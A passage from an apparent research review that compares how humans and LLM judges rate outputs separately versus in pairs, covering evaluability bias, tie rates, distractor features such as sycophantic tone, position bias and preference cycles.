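Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, while those who saw only one offered more for the one that looked new (about $24 versus $20). The difference between the two groups that saw only one dictionary was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing both and seeing one was highly significant.

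Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries. This bias can occur without any noise, so even a thousand careful buyers who each saw one dictionary could, on average, value the worse one more.

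Two further experiments made the reversal appear or disappear. In one, students valued televisions with numerical ratings for picture clarity and warranty. There was no reversal when both ratings were just numbers, but one appeared when students learned that the warranty rating was a length in months, which made it easy to judge alone. The other experiment used two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the player with better sound, while those who saw only one offered more for the player with larger capacity. When Hsee added that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market, even students who saw only one player offered more for the better sound.

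The CD result matters for pointwise scoring because information about the range substituted for a comparison. The count of 201 in the chlorine example is as hard to assess alone as a distortion figure. A pointwise judge might get much of the benefit of comparison from a list of other candidates' results. Whether reward models respond to such information as Hsee's students did is a separate empirical question.

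People who rate options separately can even favour one that is worse in every way that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both preferred the larger set. A replication with 403 participants confirmed the preference for the smaller set when people saw only one, but support for the preference for the larger set when they saw both was weaker. The replication was the subject of SIPS's psychology conference talk *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025).

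Comparison also distorts judgment, since it may make a difference that hardly matters look important just by drawing attention to it. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, describes an experiment on how happy people expect to be after selling 80, 160 or 240 books. People who saw the alternatives together overpredicted the effect of the numbers on happiness, relative to people who saw only one. The replication had mixed results overall, but it did reproduce this finding.

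Equivalent outputs have no difference in results to compare. If both dictionaries had 20,000 entries, the torn cover would be the only difference between them, and it would be just as visible when people saw the two together. Hsee's theory therefore gives a reason to expect comparisons to improve choices between outputs from different equivalence groups, but no reason to expect raters to judge outputs from the same group as tied.

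### When the items are worth the same

A few studies included equal items without setting out to study them. Carterette and colleagues kept web pages that had the same content at different addresses, because the address occasionally helped, for instance by containing a product number. Their assessors had to prefer one page, and the researchers expected this to cause some of the disagreement in the comparisons. On a rating scale, an assessor could have given both pages the same label.

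People don't reliably give equivalent outputs the same score. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated the movements of simulated robots and frequently gave different ratings to movements that had earned similar rewards. But movements with similar rewards aren't necessarily equivalent, since one may look smoother. The participants also made no comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether comparing works better than scoring.

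A proper test would give people outputs that have been checked to give the same result, and have some people rate them separately and others compare them with ties allowed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used part of this design. It included pairs of identical responses to check that its annotators recognised them as identical, but the annotators were rating similarity, not quality.

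Even if people did call equivalent outputs equal, the training procedure might discard that answer. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and trained the model to predict that each clip had an even chance of being preferred. Bansal and colleagues removed them, arguing that a model can't learn from a tie under the comparison loss. Ties made up 31% of their human comparisons and 47% of their AI annotator's. Most or all of the AI's ties were cases where its verdict had changed with the order of the responses. The tie loss described earlier would have let them keep these pairs.

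## The same AI judge asked to score and to compare

An AI judge can score two answers in separate calls and then compare them in another. Most of the human studies gave the two formats to different people, so this design comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. When the answers differ in quality, comparison usually agrees better with the correct or human verdict than separate scoring does. When they are equal in quality, the judge often picks a winner in the comparison where its separate scores would tie. Both patterns have exceptions and depend partly on how coarse the scores are.

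### Equally good answers in a more attractive tone

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how a judge's verdict changes with distractor features, which are attractive but irrelevant to the stated criterion. The features were assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (long and elaborate phrasing) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. To score, a judge rated one response from 1 to 7. To compare, it read two responses in both orders, choosing A, B or a tie each time, and the experimenters combined the results.

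One experiment used chatbot responses to the open-ended questions in MT-Bench. The experimenters recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another language model add a distractor feature to the losing response. They instructed that model to change only the tone and to leave even factual errors in place. A pair flipped if the judge then preferred the rewritten response. The table gives the share of pairs that flipped, averaged over the four judges.

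| Distractor feature | Flips when scoring (%) | Flips when comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0 | 35.5 |
| Prolixity | 9.3 | 35.2 |
| Sycophancy | 9.7 | 34.9 |

Larger judges were not consistently more resistant. In comparisons, the large Llama model flipped more often than the small one (37.8% against 32.8%), but the large Qwen model flipped less often (32.3% against 38.0%).

These responses have no checked result, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. A rewrite may make a weak answer clearer as well as more confident. A second dataset avoids this problem. Each of its 400 prompts has a question and three formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The judge's only criterion is how well a response follows these instructions, which a program can check by matching strings. Two responses that pass every check are functionally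 equivalent in this narrow sense, although their content may differ.

The table shows how often each judge called two equally compliant responses a tie.

| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when scoring (%) | 84.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Ties when comparing (%) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

When comparing responses, the judges could declare a tie but rarely did. They tended to choose the response with the distractor feature, even though they were instructed to be objective and ignore length.

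Tripathi and colleagues also tested what happens when one response is better. For each prompt, they produced one response that followed all three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. Without distractors, the two large judges usually ranked the compliant response higher in both formats, especially when the other response broke more instructions. The researchers then added a distractor by making only the non-compliant response more assertive. This overturned correct verdicts in comparisons, where accuracy fell sharply, mostly when the response broke one or two instructions. Accuracy in scoring barely changed.

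The effect also appeared in rankings of whole chatbots. When the experimenters made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking built from comparisons and moved less in one built from scores.

### How the scores came to be identical

The high tie rates for scoring are odd, because Tripathi and colleagues did not use the single digit that a judge would write. They used an average weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each digit:

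$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p(k \mid x,y)$$

Suppose a judge reading a plain response assigns a probability of 0.80 to a rating of 7 and 0.20 to a rating of 6, which makes the weighted score 6.80. If the probabilities for the assertive version are 0.85 and 0.15, its score is 6.85. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so weighted scores should hardly ever tie. Yet the paper defines a tie as identical scores and describes no rounding.

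Rounding to whole numbers would explain the ties, since 6.80 and 6.85 both become 7. Or the judges may have given 7 a probability so close to 1 that the computer stored it as 1, which is plausible for responses that follow every instruction. If the scores were rounded, a tie means only that the distractor moved the score too little to reach another whole number. The assertive version could still have scored slightly higher before rounding nearly every time.

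This limits what the tie rates imply for scalar reward models, which almost never tie. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring output, whether it leads by 0.05 or by 5. The scalar reward model scored the two wrong chlorine queries 1.16 apart, a difference that a coarse rating scale could have rounded to a tie. A prompted judge's ties on equivalent outputs are therefore partly evidence about its rating scale.

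A coarse scale could also reduce the number of flips. If two responses score 5 and 6 and the rewrite raises the weaker one to 6, the result is a tie instead of a flip. If the MT-Bench scores were unrounded, this would not apply, and the contrast between 9% and 35% would be better evidence that scoring is robust than the tie rates are.

A judge can also reach a high tie rate by giving every response the same score, which is useless for telling them apart. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scoring and comparing in how well judges agreed with reference labels, but many of its judges had scored every response the same.

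### Pairs with a real difference

*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows that those ties can keep a judge from identifying the better response. It tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot uses information about a user appropriately. Five judges assessed 403 pairs, each containing an appropriate response and a matched response with an error. When they scored responses separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two responses, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

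Most of that gap comes from ties. If a coin toss had settled each tied pair, scoring would have been right about 81% of the time, eight points below comparison. But the judge favored the wrong response in only about 1% of pairs when scoring, versus 11% when comparing. The better format depends on whether a tie does less harm than an error.

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence for comparison. It includes human grades from 1 to 5 for pairs of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, covering qualities such as fluency and local tone. AI judges graded either one response alone or both in one call. Whitehouse and colleagues call the second method pairwise, but it is joint scoring, since the judges grade both responses without choosing between them.

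They report macro-F1 and preference accuracy. F1 for a grade combines how often the judge is right when it gives that grade with how often it gives that grade to responses that deserve it. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's two grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades.

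| Judge | Macro-F1, one response | Macro-F1, both | Preference accuracy, one response (%) | Preference accuracy, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 55.3 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 45.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 59.2 |

All eight judges improved on both measures, and the largest gain in Macro-F1 was 12.4 points. The judges never had to name a winner and could give both responses the same grade, so the gains must come from seeing the other response. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the judge gave only a verdict on the pair. A joint scorer could in principle use the comparison and still give two equivalent outputs equal scores.

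Seeing another response gives a judge some of the same help as a good rubric. A detailed description of each grade raised Macro-F1 by 4.3 points on average when judges graded one response, but by only about one point when they graded both. Examples of what a 2 or a 4 looks like evidently do not replace a second response to the same prompt. Giving the judge three graded examples also improved its separate grades, but hardly changed preference accuracy, which stayed about 15 points below that of judges who saw both responses.

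However, the data favours joint scoring because the human annotators whose grades the judge was meant to match also saw both responses when they graded them. The gap might have been narrower if each annotator had seen only one response. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models, where training on comparisons looked better when people evaluated the results by comparing them.

### Images, video and whole systems

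*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that read both text and images, measuring accuracy as how often a judge's preference matched a human's. With Qwen3-VL 8B as the judge in both formats, switching from scores to comparisons raised accuracy from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated images. On two benchmarks of edited images, it rose from 58.3% to 83.7% and from 73.4% to 83.9%. The 49.1% is below chance for a choice between two options, which suggests that tied scores counted as errors, so coarse scores may explain part of the gain here too.

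UnifiedReward, a reward model built on the same Qwen model, did better comparing than scoring on four of the five benchmarks, but fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on the fifth. Comparison may have helped it less because it had specialised training.

The paper's most striking result is that rankings of image-editing models based on comparisons matched LMArena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, much more closely than rankings based on scores. The Spearman correlation with LMArena, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for comparisons and 0.36 for scores. But the judge also changed, with Qwen3-VL 8B making the comparisons and GPT-4.1 supplying the scores, most of which came from earlier publications.

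The correlations also cover only seven models. GPT Image 1 came second by score but fifth in the human ranking. Without it, the correlation would rise from 0.36 to 0.54 for scores and from 0.86 to 0.94 for comparisons. Comparisons would still have the higher correlation, but the exact size of the gap means little. The accuracy figures are better evidence about the effect of the format because they use the same judge for both formats.

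Li and colleagues also report that comparisons are more consistent than scores, meaning more repeatable. They ran the same judge five times on the same pairs, turned its scores into preferences, and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for scoring and 0.86 for comparing on one benchmark, and 0.52 and 0.66 on another. Agreement between runs doesn't measure functional inconsistency, however.

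*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measures how reliably a single judge can tell whole chatbots apart. Four judges compared each of twelve chatbots with the same baseline on 24 questions. The study estimates that with comparisons, a single judge's reliability could approach 0.986 as the number of questions grows. For scores from a generic rubric, the limit was only 0.623, but MT-Bench's own scoring prompt raised it to 0.798, so some of the weakness of scoring comes from poor prompts.

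### Keeping a ranking when the prompt changes

Comparing responses instead of scoring them can make a judge both more accurate and less stable. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what kind of answer a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four prompts and four responses in different styles, and a different response is the most suitable for each prompt. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention. Every prompt comes in three phrasings.

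They measure consistency as the share of prompts for which all three phrasings produce an identical ranking of the four responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the suitable response scores strictly higher than an unsuitable one.

| Judge | How it judges | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | scalar score | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | separate scores | 58.1 | 40.0 |
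| Qwen3 235B | joint ranking | 69.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | separate scores | 52.5 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | joint ranking | 67.8 | 10.1 |

The same language model was 12 to 15 points more accurate when it ranked all four responses together than when it scored them separately, but it was far less consistent. The small scalar model was as accurate as the best joint ranking and kept its ranking more than three times as often.

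Two design details probably widen these gaps. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each joint ranking, so a judge with position bias could change its ranking even if the new phrasing had no effect. The separate scores were whole numbers from 1 to 10, which makes ties likely. Ties count as errors in accuracy, but a judge that gives all four responses an 8 under every phrasing could count as consistent. A scalar model has neither problem, because response order can't affect its scores and it rarely produces ties.

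A scalar score doesn't guarantee stability. Seven of the eight scalar models kept their ranking for 49% to 60% of prompts, while the eighth did so for less than 1%. The test also rewords the prompt but not the responses. *RMGAP* uses style as its criterion, so a model can do well on it and still score two equivalent queries differently because of their style.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

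*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's scores conflict with its own pairwise comparisons. A conflict occurs when the response with the higher score fails to win the comparison, or when two responses have equal scores but one wins. On a 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted on 28.0% of pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's on 23.3% and Llama 3.2 3B's on 36.7%.

The paper attributes these conflicts mainly to coarse scoring, where two responses of different quality can both get a 4. It instead uses a 100-point scale and an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, which lowered the conflict rates to 22.6%, 14.9% and 29.2%.

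Finer scoring could do harm when outputs are equivalent. Suppose two equivalent programs correctly get the same score of 4, but the comparison wrongly favours the one with more comments. Finer scores of 4.1 and 3.9 would remove the conflict by making the scores wrong too. A lower conflict rate is an improvement only if the new scores reflect a real difference.

Both judges that Yagubyan tested picked winners on questions where they scored the responses almost equally. On many of these questions, the winner changed from trial to trial. The scores look more sensible than the verdicts, but the study didn't independently check that the responses were equally good.

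Developers can also train a judge to reach the same verdict whether it scores or compares. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewarded a judge during reinforcement learning when its scores and comparisons led to the same verdict. For eight existing judges, the two verdicts matched between 46% and 61% of the time. The trained judge reached 65.5%, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from, so its verdicts still differed between formats about a third of the time.

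### Equal quality, unequal quality and misleading differences

One simple way to reconcile these results is that comparison helps when candidates differ in quality, but leads judges to report a difference when there is none. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested pairwise judges under both conditions. They wrote responses that met anywhere from zero to five of the requirements on a five-item checklist. Some pairs met the same requirements in different words, some differed by one or more requirements, and some were identical texts.

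| Judge | Names a winner, identical texts (%) | Names a winner, same requirements met (%) | Picks the response that meets one more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 100 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 26 | 94 |

All three judges recognised identical texts as a tie, but two of them named a winner almost every time when only the wording differed. Qwen2.5 14B always detected a real difference when the outputs differed by one requirement, but it also nearly always reported a difference when there was none. Its verdict alone therefore can't show whether two outputs differ in quality.

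Much of the invented preference depended on the position of the responses. When Usami and colleagues swapped the responses, Llama chose the same position both times in 58 of 60 equal pairs. Comparing in both orders and treating a contradiction as a tie would fix those cases. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same position both times in 32 pairs, but in another 27 it chose the same response in both orders. Swapping can't remove that preference for a response, which corresponds to a surface term in a scalar model's score.

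Newer judges can also have strong preferences between equivalent answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and blocks of evidence to answers without changing their substance. On one set of 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The added length did not account for the effect. The judges appeared to treat a source label as a sign that the answer was supported, and their explanations often described the cited answer as more verifiable.

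The other half of the reconciliation is less certain, because comparison can also hurt when one answer is better. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary pairs of chatbot responses and adversarial pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The scores were averages weighted by the judge's probabilities, so ties can't explain the differences.

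| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring (%) | Ordinary pairs, comparing (%) | Adversarial pairs, scoring (%) | Adversarial pairs, comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Every pair in this table has a better response, yet comparison helped on the ordinary pairs and hurt on the adversarial ones. Tripathi and colleagues' assertive rule-breakers show the same pattern. The effect of comparison seems to depend on whether the most noticeable difference between two answers favours the better one. Seeing both answers makes the right choice easier if it does, but can make the distractor more influential if it favours the worse answer. When the answers are equivalent, the judge can notice only differences in surface form.

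The size of the real difference also matters. GPT-4o lost only two points on adversarial pairs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 16. Zhao, Wang and Chen found that the newer judges chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time, even when the wrong one had citations. Distractors are therefore most likely to mislead a judge when the real difference is small or hard to see, as it may be between two long queries.

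### Letting the judge declare a tie

Telling the judge to ignore presentation and declare a tie when the substance is equal works on equivalent pairs, but it can also hide real differences. With a stricter prompt, Qwen2.5 32B no longer named any winners among Usami and colleagues' equal pairs. However, when outputs differed by one requirement, it found the difference in 50% of pairs, down from 94%, and declared ties in the cases it missed.

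Zhao, Wang and Chen found the same trade-off with newer judges. Under their strictest prompt, worse answers with citations never won. But under some of the stricter prompts, the judges declared ties when both answers were correct but one left out a necessary step in its reasoning. Human annotators clearly preferred one answer in most of those pairs.

Li and colleagues forbade ties in individual comparisons for this reason. When Qwen3-VL 8B could declare a tie, it did so in nearly 40% of the pairs for which people had a clear preference. Forcing a choice raised its accuracy on those pairs from 54.9% to 83.9%. That test leaves out pairs that people considered equal, where a forced choice can only be wrong. When ties were allowed, the judge correctly declared one on 65.4% of those equal pairs. Their system recovers some ties by comparing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the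 two results conflict.

Asking a judge to assess each answer separately and then compare the assessments may work better than giving it a stricter prompt. Jeong, Park and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it chose. When they had judges use the two-step method, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2%, and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the method lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points each and made little difference to the other two judges.

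Another method removes the distractor before the comparison. Zhao, Wang and Chen used one call to turn each answer into a plain record of its conclusion and reasoning, without the citation formatting, and another to compare the records. The judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a moderate difference. The method requires knowing in advance which features are irrelevant, and the first call must not remove anything important.

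When the candidates are programs or queries, running them can identify ties without a judge, as in R³-SQL. A distractor can still mislead a judge comparing queries with different results.

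## Order effects, cycles and dependence on the other candidates

A scalar reward model scores each candidate separately, so its rankings contain no cycles and don't depend on the order in which the candidates are presented. Adding or removing a third candidate also doesn't change how the other two rank against each other.

These guarantees hold only if the scores are fixed and the system ranks directly by score. A prompted judge that samples a new score for every comparison can contradict itself, and so can a system that treats close scores as ties. If scores within 0.5 count as ties, 5.0 ties with 4.6 and 4.6 ties with 4.2, but 5.0 beats 4.2. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six prompted judges and found that the scores they choose also depend partly on where each score option appears in the rubric. But if every candidate gets the same rubric, the order of the candidates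 still doesn't matter.

Pairwise and listwise judges read several candidates at once and have none of these guarantees.

### A cycle that contains two equivalent queries

J and S are the two wrong chlorine queries, one with a join and the other with a subquery, and C is the correct one. If a pairwise judge preferred J to C, C to S, and S to J, each query would have one win and one loss, so counting wins would give a three-way tie. In a knockout, the winner would be whichever query sat out the first round. If J and C met first, for example, J would win and then lose to S. The correct query would win in only one of the three possible draws.

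In any three-way cycle, each candidate beats one of the others and loses to the other. If two of the three are equivalent, one of them must beat the third and the other must lose to it. Such a cycle always contains a functional inconsistency, because replacing a candidate with an equivalent one changes the verdict. Grouping candidates by result removes the cycle, since the system no longer compares J with S, which both return 201. But one of them beats C and the other loses to it, so 201 and 71 are tied at one vote each.

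Groups can form cycles too, even if the judge has a fixed score for every query and always prefers the higher one. Suppose three groups contain queries with these scores:

| Group | Scores of its queries |
|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 |

Suppose group P wins five of its nine comparisons with group Q, Q wins five of nine with group R, and R wins five of nine with P. In R³-SQL, all three groups would pass the low vote threshold against both rivals, so the tie-break would choose the two finalists. If it chose P and Q, P would win, even though R beats P.

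### Order effects grow as candidates get closer

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates a judge's preference for a candidate from its preference for a position. The judge compares two responses on a scale from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better), then compares them again in the opposite order. If $q$ is its preference for one candidate and $b$ its preference for the first position, the two verdicts are

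$$v_{\text{original}} = q + b \qquad\qquad v_{\text{swapped}} = -q + b$$

Half the difference between the verdicts gives $q$, and half their sum gives $b$. The judge picks the same position both times whenever $b$ is larger than $q$ in absolute value. With $b = 0.5$ and $q = 1.5$, the verdicts are 2.0 and −1.0, so the same candidate wins in both orders. If $q$ is 0.2 instead, the verdicts are 0.7 and 0.3, so the first position wins both times. The formula is only approximate near the ends of the scale, where verdicts are capped.

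For equivalent outputs, $q$ reflects only a preference for one surface form. If a judge has even a modest position bias, swapping the order of the outputs should therefore change its verdict more often when they are equivalent than when they are clearly unequal.

The size of the bias depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot responses that contain advertising, reports that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in an average of 31.4% of cases when the responses were swapped, and that the most stable judge did so in 24.4%.

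Several studies find that order matters more when candidates are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges and found that the quality gap strongly affected whether verdicts stayed the same when the candidates were swapped, while length had little effect. But part of this relationship comes from how they calculated the gap. They used the same verdicts, taking the distance between a candidate's win rate and 50% and counting each pair with contradictory verdicts as half a win. If 40% of a candidate's pairs are contradictory, its win rate can't exceed 80% and the gap can't exceed 30 points.

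*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* avoids this problem by controlling where the answers come from. It uses two sets of answers to each of 650 questions. The first set comes from six models of very different ability, and the second is six answers from a single strong model. A separate reward model scored the answers in the second set closer together. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the two answers were swapped, including changes to or from a tie.

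| Judge | Answers from six models (%) | Answers from one model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Human annotators | 14.5 | 33.2 |

All 13 AI judges were less consistent on the closer answers. The rates include some random variation because the judges sampled their verdicts. The human rates also include disagreement between people, because different annotators judged the two orders. The second set resembles best-of-N selection, where all the candidates usually come from one model.

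The effect varies in strength. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared academic papers and found that verdicts were more consistent when the gap in review scores was larger, but the relationship was weak.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) comes closer to testing exact equality. It includes 518 pairs in which the criteria split evenly between two responses. None of the six judges chose the same response in both orders. Two always declined to pick a winner. The other four occasionally picked one, and it was always the response shown first. Llama 3.1 8B behaved much the same way on Usami and colleagues' equal pairs.

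### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the candidates the second time, and combine the verdicts. Averaging them cancels $b$ and leaves $q$. Other methods accept a winner only if both verdicts agree, and they handle contradictions differently. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) leaves contradictory pairs out of the ranking and reports them separately, because averaging would hide which pairs the judge could not resolve.

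All of these methods double the number of calls, and none removes a preference for surface form that persists when the candidates are swapped, such as the one Usami and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 14B.

A tie from contradictory verdicts doesn't show that the candidates are equal. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined 929 ties that a Qwen judge produced over four calls. In 905 of them, the judge had chosen the first-shown candidate in all four calls. Position outweighed any difference the judge saw in those cases, which can happen whether the two queries are equivalent or one is right and the other wrong. Developers therefore can't use these ties to group queries as equivalent.

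### Rewarding order-consistent verdicts

Han and colleagues trained R³-SQL's pairwise ranker to resist order effects. During reinforcement learning, they presented each pair of a correct and an incorrect query in both orders. A wrong verdict earned a reward of 0, a correct verdict earned 1, and a correct verdict that stayed correct after the swap earned 1.5. Consistency therefore earned nothing when the verdicts were wrong.

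The table shows how often each version chose the same query in both orders. The last column gives the highest accuracy possible at that rate, averaged over the two orders.

| Training | Same query in both orders (%) | Highest possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 68.9 |
| Reward for correctness only | 45.6 | 72.8 |
| Added reward for order consistency | 57.5 | 78.7 |

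A judge that chose at random each time would pick the same query in both orders half the time. The first two rates are lower, which suggests a strong preference for one position. A judge that changes its verdict after a swap is right in one order and wrong in the other, so if it is consistent on a share $c$ of pairs, its average accuracy cannot exceed $(1+c)/2$.

Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.1% for the version trained only for correctness. This is above its limit of 72.8%, so the accuracy test must have used different pairs or only one order. The 76.1% figure probably overstates how dependable the ranker was on the pairs used to test consistency.

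Even the best version changed its verdict on more than 42% of pairs. Training used only pairs with one correct and one incorrect query, so it never rewarded the ranker for treating equivalent queries alike. It also did not cover comparisons between two wrong groups, which R³-SQL makes whenever the candidates include more than one wrong result.

Han and colleagues also present the pointwise ranker as protection against position bias, because its scores don't depend on order. Removing it lowered accuracy on BIRD from 75.03% to 74.19%, a difference of about 13 questions. But this also removed a second assessment of the queries, so the drop doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reducing order effects.

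### How often judges produce cycles

Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases in UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses, where a judge preferred response A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. They found such cases in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. If every verdict were a coin toss with no ties, a quarter of all sets of three responses would form cycles.

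Gupta and Kumar's much higher figures, 33% to 67%, are the share of documents with at least one cycle, and the chance of finding one rises quickly with the number of candidates. Thirty-two candidates form 4,960 sets of three, so if 1% of those sets were cycles, there would be about 50 cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) tested whether cycles become more common when candidates are similar. GPT-4 Turbo compared responses from three chatbots to each of 805 instructions. The researchers averaged its preferences over both orders and counted averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. Their measure of non-transitivity includes inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The last column shows results without the tie range, where almost all the non-transitive cases are strict cycles.

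| Chatbots compared | Non-transitive, with ties (%) | Non-transitive, without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 0.25 |
| Only the two stronger ones close | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| Only the two weaker ones close | 5.96 | 1.24 |
| All close | 8.45 | 2.86 |

Similar candidates produce more cycles, but most of the cases in the middle column involve ties. In every setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, had rates of 21% to 23% with ties and no more than 2% without them. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders often gave a preference near 50%.

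Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but isn't its only cause. They suggest that a judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs, preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail. There is little evidence for this second cause. When all three chatbots were closely matched, 68 instructions produced non-transitive verdicts, and in 67 of them at least one of the three comparisons changed with the order in which the answers were shown. The other came from the 217 instructions on which all three comparisons were stable. Position bias may not have caused the 67 cases, though, because closely matched answers could make verdicts both order-dependent and cyclic.

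*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* supports the same conclusion. Six answers make 15 pairs per question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25.0% of them, or 3.75 on average. Each contradiction requires changing at least one verdict to get a consistent ranking. The smallest number of changes that produced such a ranking averaged 4.08, so cycles and inconsistent ties added only about 0.33.

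Giving the judge fixed criteria makes its verdicts somewhat more consistent. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, contradictions between orders fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, written reasoning raised the number of instructions with stable comparisons from 217 to 301, but also raised the number with non-transitive verdicts from 68 to 153.

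Judging in both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with random order. The reduction was smallest when all three chatbots were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's non-transitive cases rose slightly.

### Allowing ties

A tie option gives the judge a correct answer for equivalent outputs, though judges often fail to use it on matched responses. The option can also create new inconsistencies. When Xu and colleagues added it in tests with written reasoning, the number of instructions with stable comparisons fell from 301 to 210. Non-transitive cases rose from 47 to 92 when the researchers didn't count near-even preferences as ties, but fell slightly, from 153 to 144, when they did. The harm therefore depends partly on how they count ties.

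To turn verdicts with ties into scores, researchers can use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970. *LLMAdBench* applies it to human judgments. If $d = r_i - r_j$ is the difference between two scores, then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu} \qquad\qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

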